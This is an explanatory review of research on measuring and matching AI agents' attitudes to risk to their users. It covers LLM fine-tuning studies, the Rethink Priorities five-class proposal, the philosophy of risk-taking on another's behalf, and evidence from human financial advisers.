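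Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two attitudes, one almost indifferent to risk and one averse to it, and report that its choices matched both targets closely. The target attitudes in either study did not belong to a real person. Together, the studies make it likely that a developer who knew a user's attitude to risk could train a model to match it, at least for choices like those in the training data, but finding out that attitude is still harder.

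### Guessing an attitude from a description

Asking a language model to infer someone's risk attitude from a description takes less effort than collecting their choices. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested this approach with two small models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used 400 fictional people, half men and half women, whose descriptions another language model had written.

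When the researchers asked Llama directly whether each person was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, it classified 44% of the men but only 4% of the women as risk-loving, and 94.5% of the women as risk-averse. Women in the German household survey also reported less willingness to take risks on average, but a difference between averages does not justify classifying nearly every woman as risk-averse.

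Men and women still differed when the models played each person and divided $10 between a share fund and a safe government bond. Llama put an average of $6.33 into the fund for men and $5.11 for women. The difference disappeared in a harder task, in which the models compared gambles with sure amounts and Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers. For Llama, the parameter that is above 1 for someone drawn to risky gains was 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. The weight of losses relative to gains was about 0.5 for both, so losses counted about half as much as gains. The same model had described almost all the women as risk-averse, but it made risk-seeking choices when playing them in this task. A model that describes a user as cautious in a written profile may therefore not choose cautiously on that user's behalf.

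Liu and colleagues tried to close this gap by training the models. They treated each model's answer to the direct question as the person's true attitude. They used direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce statements that fitted this label, such as a liking for safe investments, than statements that did not. The training data contained no choices by real people, so any stereotype in the first answers became part of the target.

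After training, the models distinguished better between new fictional people with different attitudes to losses. For people described as averse to risk in both gains and losses, Llama's weight on losses rose from 0.32 to 0.55. This was the right direction, but a weight of 0.55 means a loss counts about half as much as an equal gain, which is hardly loss aversion. The parameter for gains barely changed, from 1.220 to 1.212. Training on statements about risk had little effect on this part of the model's choices, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on choices and did change them.

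*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 1,307 real people who had chosen between lotteries in surveys in four cities. GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, received each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income and chose between the same lotteries. The table gives the average estimated $r$.

| City | Respondents | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
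|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o was more cautious than the respondents in every city, and so was o1-mini in every city but Hong Kong. Based on the Sydney figures, the respondents would want about $54 to give up the coin toss between $100 and $20, while GPT-4o would accept about $40 on their behalf.

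Translating the prompt into Chinese moved all the estimates for Nanjing and Hong Kong further from the real values. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's $r$ rose from 0.36 to 0.95, compared with the respondents' 0.13. The facts about each person were the same in both languages, so the estimates fail the rewording check.

These results concern groups, because Song and colleagues estimated $r$ from age, gender, education and income. Two respondents who shared all four received the same estimate, even if they had made very different choices. Even a perfect match with the table's first column would not show that a model could distinguish a cautious person from a reckless one with the same four characteristics.

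Financial firms often use a questionnaire instead of lotteries. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B answer one from the American broker Charles Schwab, 100 times for each description of an investor. The models' average risk scores were 9 to 11 when they were told they were risk-averse, and 34 to 39 when they were told they were risk-seeking. This was to be expected, as some of the questions are about willingness to take risks and use nearly the same words as those descriptions.

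The models also inferred risk attitudes from facts that need not reflect them. An investor with below-average wealth scored between 7 and 13, about the same as one described as risk-averse, while one with above-average wealth scored about 30. People with little money may be less able to afford a loss, but that is different from disliking risk. The models also disagreed about other consequences. GPT-4o gave a risk-seeking investor a longer time horizon than a risk-averse one, whereas Gemini gave the risk-seeking investor a much shorter one. Cho and colleagues did not compare any of these answers with those of real investors.

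### The models' own attitudes to risk

A model that knows little about a user may fall back on its own default attitude to risk. Given no description beyond "an individual investor", GPT-4o had an average risk score of 24.7 on the Schwab questionnaire, compared with 20.0 for Gemini and 19.7 for Llama. The same user could therefore get riskier advice from one assistant than from another before saying anything about risk.

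Buchanan and Foster measured such defaults in twelve models in June 2026. Each model chose between two portfolios with stated average returns and standard deviations, a measure of how much returns vary. The researchers modelled the value of a portfolio as

$$V=\mu-c\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the average return, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $c$ is the penalty on risk. Every model had a positive $c$, so all twelve were risk averse, but the estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. GPT-4o, with a $c$ of 0.007, would prefer the first. GPT-4o mini, with a $c$ of 0.004, would prefer the second.

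The models nearly always ranked portfolios consistently and preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But when both portfolios were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one label, and GPT-4o gave one label a probability of more than 99%. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the original two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other.

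Buchanan and Foster point out that favouring a label does no harm when the portfolios are identical, and that changes in the strength of a preference affect the choice only when the options are close. Close choices matter more than this suggests for an assistant that learns about its user. The row where someone switches in a Holt–Laury list shows their attitude to risk because they are nearly indifferent there. If a model simulates a user, the order of the options could decide the very choices meant to reveal that user's attitude.

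The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so their defaults may differ when they can reason first. Some models may not have a simple default. Wang and colleagues fitted a range of utility functions to the choices of six models, and the best one predicted 94% of choices for one version of Llama 3.1 8B but only 60% for a version trained to reason.

Defaults also depend on the task. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 no history, its recommendations matched those of someone who cares only about the average payoff, with both $r$ and $b$ at zero. This may be why its estimated $b$ stayed at zero for the typical user even after 125 choices. But the default cannot explain why GPT-5, after seeing the choices of the user who minded risk very little, recommended equal amounts of the two assets. Without a history, it would have told that user to put everything into the cheaper asset,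 which is close to what the user wanted.

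## The Rethink Priorities proposal to match users to risk classes

An assistant that cannot precisely measure its user's attitude to risk could put the user in a rough category. Clatterbuck and colleagues proposed this in 2024 for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking flights or investing money with little supervision. Their report, which had funding from OpenAI, contains three papers. The first is about whether an agent should share its user's attitude to risk, and the second is about what developers owe to users and society. The third, which contains the proposal, is about whether a developer could fit an agent to one person's attitude in practice.

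### Three learning methods and their data

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the quality of the available data should influence the choice of learning method, because each method needs a particular kind of data. They pair three methods with three kinds of evidence about risk.

| Learning method | What it learns from | Evidence about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Records of behaviour | What the user did when the outcome was uncertain |
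| Prompting | Instructions in ordinary language | What the user says about taking risks |
| Preference modelling | Ratings of options, or choices between them | Choices between lotteries, usually hypothetical |

Suppose the agent books flights. With imitation, it would study when the user reached the airport in the past. It could then copy those times, or infer a goal that explains them and apply that goal to an unfamiliar airport. With prompting, the user would tell it to be cautious. With preference modelling, it might offer the user a choice between two uncertain journeys. In one of the report's examples, the first journey has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of 16, and the second has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a user who cares only about the average would be indifferent.

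Each kind of data has weaknesses. A trading app may have the price of every share on the day of a purchase, but the user may have looked at only two shares. A system that treats the others as rejected options would infer preferences the user never had. Language models tend to apply instructions too broadly, so a request for caution about flights might affect other decisions. People also misremember how they behaved on particular occasions.

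Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that real behaviour is a more valid guide to risk attitudes than hypothetical choices, and that general self-reports are more reliable than choices between lotteries. They therefore lean towards imitation and prompting.

### Why lottery choices may lead to overfitting

One reason to expect overfitting from lottery data is that someone's choices may vary from one occasion to the next, and a finely adjustable model would fit some of that variation as though it were part of the person's attitude. Another is that even consistent choices may depend on the size of the stakes, the range of probabilities or whether the question describes outcomes as gains or losses.

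Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that a ready-made theory of risk would solve the problem. Some people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, seeking risk in one setting and paying to avoid it in another. Economists also disagree about which theory describes people best, and different theories may suit different people, or the same person at different times.

Noise alone is a weak argument for coarse categories, because a developer can keep a precise scale and correct for noise by moving uncertain estimates towards the average, as with the repeated ratings discussed earlier.

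Neither that correction nor more lottery choices will help if the user treats flights differently from lotteries. This objection is the stronger part of the argument, but it counts against using hypothetical lotteries as data, not against preference modelling, since a model could learn from the user's real choices between flights. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept much of this. They advise developers who use preference modelling to keep to one domain and make the questions resemble actual decisions.

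### One question and five classes

Rethink Priorities' alternative starts with a German survey question about a person's general willingness to take risks. The answer places the user in one of five classes, each with its own ready-made agent. The proposal uses the example of deciding how early to arrive for an international flight.

| Answer (0 to 10) | Class | Arrival before the flight |
|---|---|---|
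| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default, with average risk aversion | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

The developer also has to label the possible actions from safest to riskiest. Experts could do this by hand, or the developer could calculate the labels from data. For example, the most cautious agent might plan for the worst 5% of outcomes. If getting from the airport entrance to the gate usually takes an hour, but takes at least two and a half hours on one day in twenty, this agent would allow two and a half hours. At a small airport where the slowest 5% of days take at least 50 minutes, it would allow 50 minutes, whereas an agent that followed the table would arrive six hours early at both airports.

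The calculated version adapts to new odds, which a self-report alone cannot do, but it still ignores the stakes. Suppose a traveller has a 3% chance of missing her flight if she arrives two hours early and a 1% chance if she arrives three hours early, and each hour of waiting costs her the equivalent of $20. If missing the flight would cost her $500, the average total cost is $55 for two hours and $65 for three, so arriving two hours early is better on average. If she is flying to her sister's wedding and missing the flight would be as bad as losing $2,000, the averages are $100 and $80, so arriving three hours early is better. Her attitude to risk is the same on both trips, but the table would put her in a different class each time.

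After assigning a class, the system can learn from the user's behaviour, but what it learns in one domain applies only to that domain. If a user in the second most cautious class keeps booking tight connections, the agent can offer more of them without making her investments riskier. If her behaviour differs greatly from her self-report, the system may move her to another class. Clatterbuck and colleagues do not specify how much evidence this would take.

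The agent can also ask for feedback, such as whether a layover was too long. The second paper has a better question for learning about risk, in which the agent explains after a bad outcome that it had a 20% chance of happening and asks whether the user still wants decisions with that kind of risk. If users rated only the outcome, the agent might learn to avoid good bets that happened to lose.

### Should an agent copy its user?

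Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools. A proxy represents its user, for instance by writing emails and arranging meetings in the user's name, so it should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, so its developer sets its attitude to risk or limits the range of attitudes it can take.

The Rethink Priorities proposal uses retirement funds as its model for tools. It cites hypothetical results from Charles Schwab for 1970 to 2014, in which a conservative portfolio with 30% in shares returned 8.1% a year and lost at most 14.0%. An aggressive portfolio with 80% in shares returned 10.0% a year and lost at most 44.4%. Investors can choose between these portfolios without putting a number on their risk aversion. Developers could describe AI travel agents in the same way, by the share of flights missed and the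 average time spent in airports. An agent fitted to one person would have less of a track record. The five-class scheme is closer to a tool because the user's answer only selects an agent from a fixed menu.

The choice between copying a user and setting an attitude for them is part of an older problem about making risky decisions for other people. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) illustrates it with two treatments for a life-threatening condition. One costs the patient two years of life for certain. The other has a 10% chance of costing 18 years and otherwise costs none, for an average loss of 1.8 years. Suppose a relative has to choose for a cautious patient who would pick the first treatment, and that they agree on the odds and on the value of each year. The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes three views of what the relative should do:

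- On the permissive view, the relative may apply any reasonable attitude to risk, including their own, so either treatment is acceptable.
- On the required view, one attitude is right whatever the patient or the relative thinks. If that attitude is to go by the average, the relative must pick the second treatment.
- On the deferential view, the relative should follow the patient's attitude and pick the first.

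The relative in this example knows what the patient would choose, but an assistant often won't know what its user would choose. Buchak, whose theory of risk explained Kate's choice of restaurant, argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should apply the most cautious one within reason. In her example, a driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive anyway, but she doesn't need it to fix the belts first and arrive late.

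Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's rule counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of a missed gain. A client whose agent invests too cautiously is also harmed, even if the account never shrinks. Their scheme defaults to average caution, which is less caution than Buchak's rule requires.

Rethink Priorities also considers starting from averages for people like the user, but such averages are easy to misapply. They write that tall people and people with highly educated parents tend to be more risk averse, but Dohmen and colleagues, whom they cite, found the opposite. An agent built on that mistake would start by assuming that these users are more risk averse than average, when they tend to be less so.

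### Is caution valuable in itself or a means to something else?

Suppose a financial adviser makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's pension, and the bet pays off. If the client was cautious only as a way to have enough money in retirement, she got what she wanted. If she also values avoiding large risks in itself, the adviser deprived her of that even though the bet succeeded.

Thoma argues that the case for deference depends heavily on this distinction. If people value safety for its own sake, the usual reasons for respecting what they want also apply to their attitudes to risk. If caution is only a means to their other goals, someone who pursues those goals by another reasonable strategy is still acting for their good. Respect for autonomy might require deference even then, but Thoma doubts that it extends to every habit. For example, a shopper who always takes the left of two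 identical lettuces has no grounds for complaint if someone buying for her takes the one on the right. An attitude to risk may matter more than such a habit, perhaps because it is part of a person's character, but a cautious person may still want, or at least accept, a bolder agent.

The 0-to-10 question covers how willing a user is to take risks, but not how much risk she wants an agent to take for her. Two users could both answer 2, one who wants her money kept safe and another who knows she is too timid and hopes an agent will correct for it, and the scheme would give them the same agent. An assistant could ask users how much risk they want an agent to take for them.

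The distinction also matters because an agent may make far more decisions than a person would. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse it, although it gains $125 on average (the report mistakenly gives $250). A single toss loses money half the time, but 100 tosses have only about a 7% chance of an overall loss. Someone who refuses one toss because she fears ending up poorer might therefore want an agent to accept a hundred, while someone who dislikes gambling itself might find a hundred tosses worse than one. An agent that refused every toss for both of them would serve only the second person well.

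People can have both kinds of reason, and Thoma notes that the two would be hard to tell apart in practice. Clatterbuck and colleagues associate proxies with the view that risk attitudes matter in themselves, and tools with the view that those attitudes are a means to an end. They favour tools, partly because it is hard to fit an agent to one person and because some users would choose reckless agents.

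They add that we don't usually expect people who act for others to match their clients' attitudes to risk. A doctor, for example, doesn't have to order every possible test for a very anxious patient. But Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* describes an opposing argument by Makins that doctors who defer to patients' preferences about outcomes should also defer to their attitudes to risk.

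### What human financial advisers do

Financial advisers are a useful comparison because they usually ask about risk tolerance before choosing investments. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The least risk-tolerant clients held an average of 40% of their portfolio in risky assets, and the most tolerant held 80%. But risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and the other client characteristics in the data together explained only 13% of the variation in that share.

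The groups can differ by 40 points at the extremes and still explain so little of the variation if most clients are in the middle. Suppose 10% of clients are in a cautious group that averages 40%, another 10% are in a bold group that averages 80%, and the rest average 60%. If these groups explain 13% of the variation, the standard deviation within each group is about 23 points. Clients in the same group would then still have a wide range of portfolios.

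Adding the adviser's identity raised the explained variation from 13% to 32%. Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), a summary of the later published version, gives similar figures of 12% and 30% for 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients. In the earlier version, moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed the share in risky assets by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most risk-tolerant clients. The adviser's own portfolio was the strongest predictor of the client's portfolio.

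Foerster and colleagues tested whether bold clients simply choose bold advisers by looking at clients who had changed advisers, which let them control for any lasting difference between clients. Adding the adviser's identity still raised the explained variation from 30% to 45%. Clients' choice of adviser is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although some clients may have changed advisers because their attitude to risk had changed.

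These advisers behaved roughly as the permissive view allows, adjusting somewhat to the client and otherwise relying on their own attitudes. An AI agent could do the same, since language models differ in their default attitudes to risk. A fixed set of five classes would treat users who give the same answer alike. But if the developer implements a class only by telling a language model that its user is cautious, the model's default could still affect how much risk the agent takes.

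The study also helps show whether clients gain when someone overrides their caution. Foerster and colleagues estimated how much risk households would take without an adviser, using a change in regulation that made advisers scarcer. For the households affected, having an adviser raised the share in risky assets by 30 percentage points. If risky assets return 6 percentage points a year more than safe ones, the larger share adds 1.8% of the portfolio a year. But advised clients also paid about 1.7% a year more in fees than they would have paid for a lifecycle fund, which reduces risk automatically as the investor ages. Fees therefore used up nearly all of the extra return that clients earned by taking more risk.

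### Testing the five classes

The arrival times in Clatterbuck and colleagues' table are illustrations. The researchers did not run an experiment, and they have no data showing that people who answer 8 like to arrive two hours early. They acknowledge that the scheme needs more research and that some users might be happier with an agent whose attitude to risk differs from their own.

The scheme also handles differences between domains poorly at the start. The German survey found correlations of about 0.5 between answers for different areas of life. Suppose the average answer is 5 in every area and answers are equally spread out. If someone gives a general answer of 9, the best guess for her answer about travel is then 7, which belongs in a less extreme class. The scheme would give her the agent for a 9, which would on average be too bold, and very cautious users would get agents that are on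 average too cautious. The standard deviation of individual answers around the best guess would also be 87% of that in the whole population, so the general answer removes little of the uncertainty.

Learning within each domain would eventually correct this, but someone who flies twice a year or chooses a pension once in a decade provides few choices to learn from. It would be easier to ask a separate question about each domain, as the German survey does for money, health and driving. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend domain-specific questions for preference modelling but start their own scheme with a general question.

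Because the classes are broad, a small change in a user's answer has no effect unless it crosses a boundary. A user whose answer moves from 4 to 6 would keep the same agent, while one whose answer moves from 6 to 7 would get a different agent and start arriving at the airport an hour later.

The report also predates most of the per-user reward models described earlier, so it does not assess them. Those models learn shared features from many people and only a few weights for each person, which reduces the risk of fitting noise. But their developers mostly tested them on choices between chatbot answers, which reveal little about attitudes to risk. GPT-5 came close to the best allocation for a typical simulated investor after five choices, but that investor never made mistakes. The result therefore does not address the inconsistency of real people, to which Clatterbuck and colleagues attribute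 most of the difficulty.

A model could also combine the two approaches by starting from a user's answer and then learning from her real choices. A useful experiment would compare this combination with the five classes alone, a model based only on past choices, and an agent with average caution for everyone, measuring how well each predicts users' later decisions with their own money or time. To test whether matching helps, researchers could give some users an agent from a class other than their own without telling them, then compare their satisfaction with that of matched users after several months.
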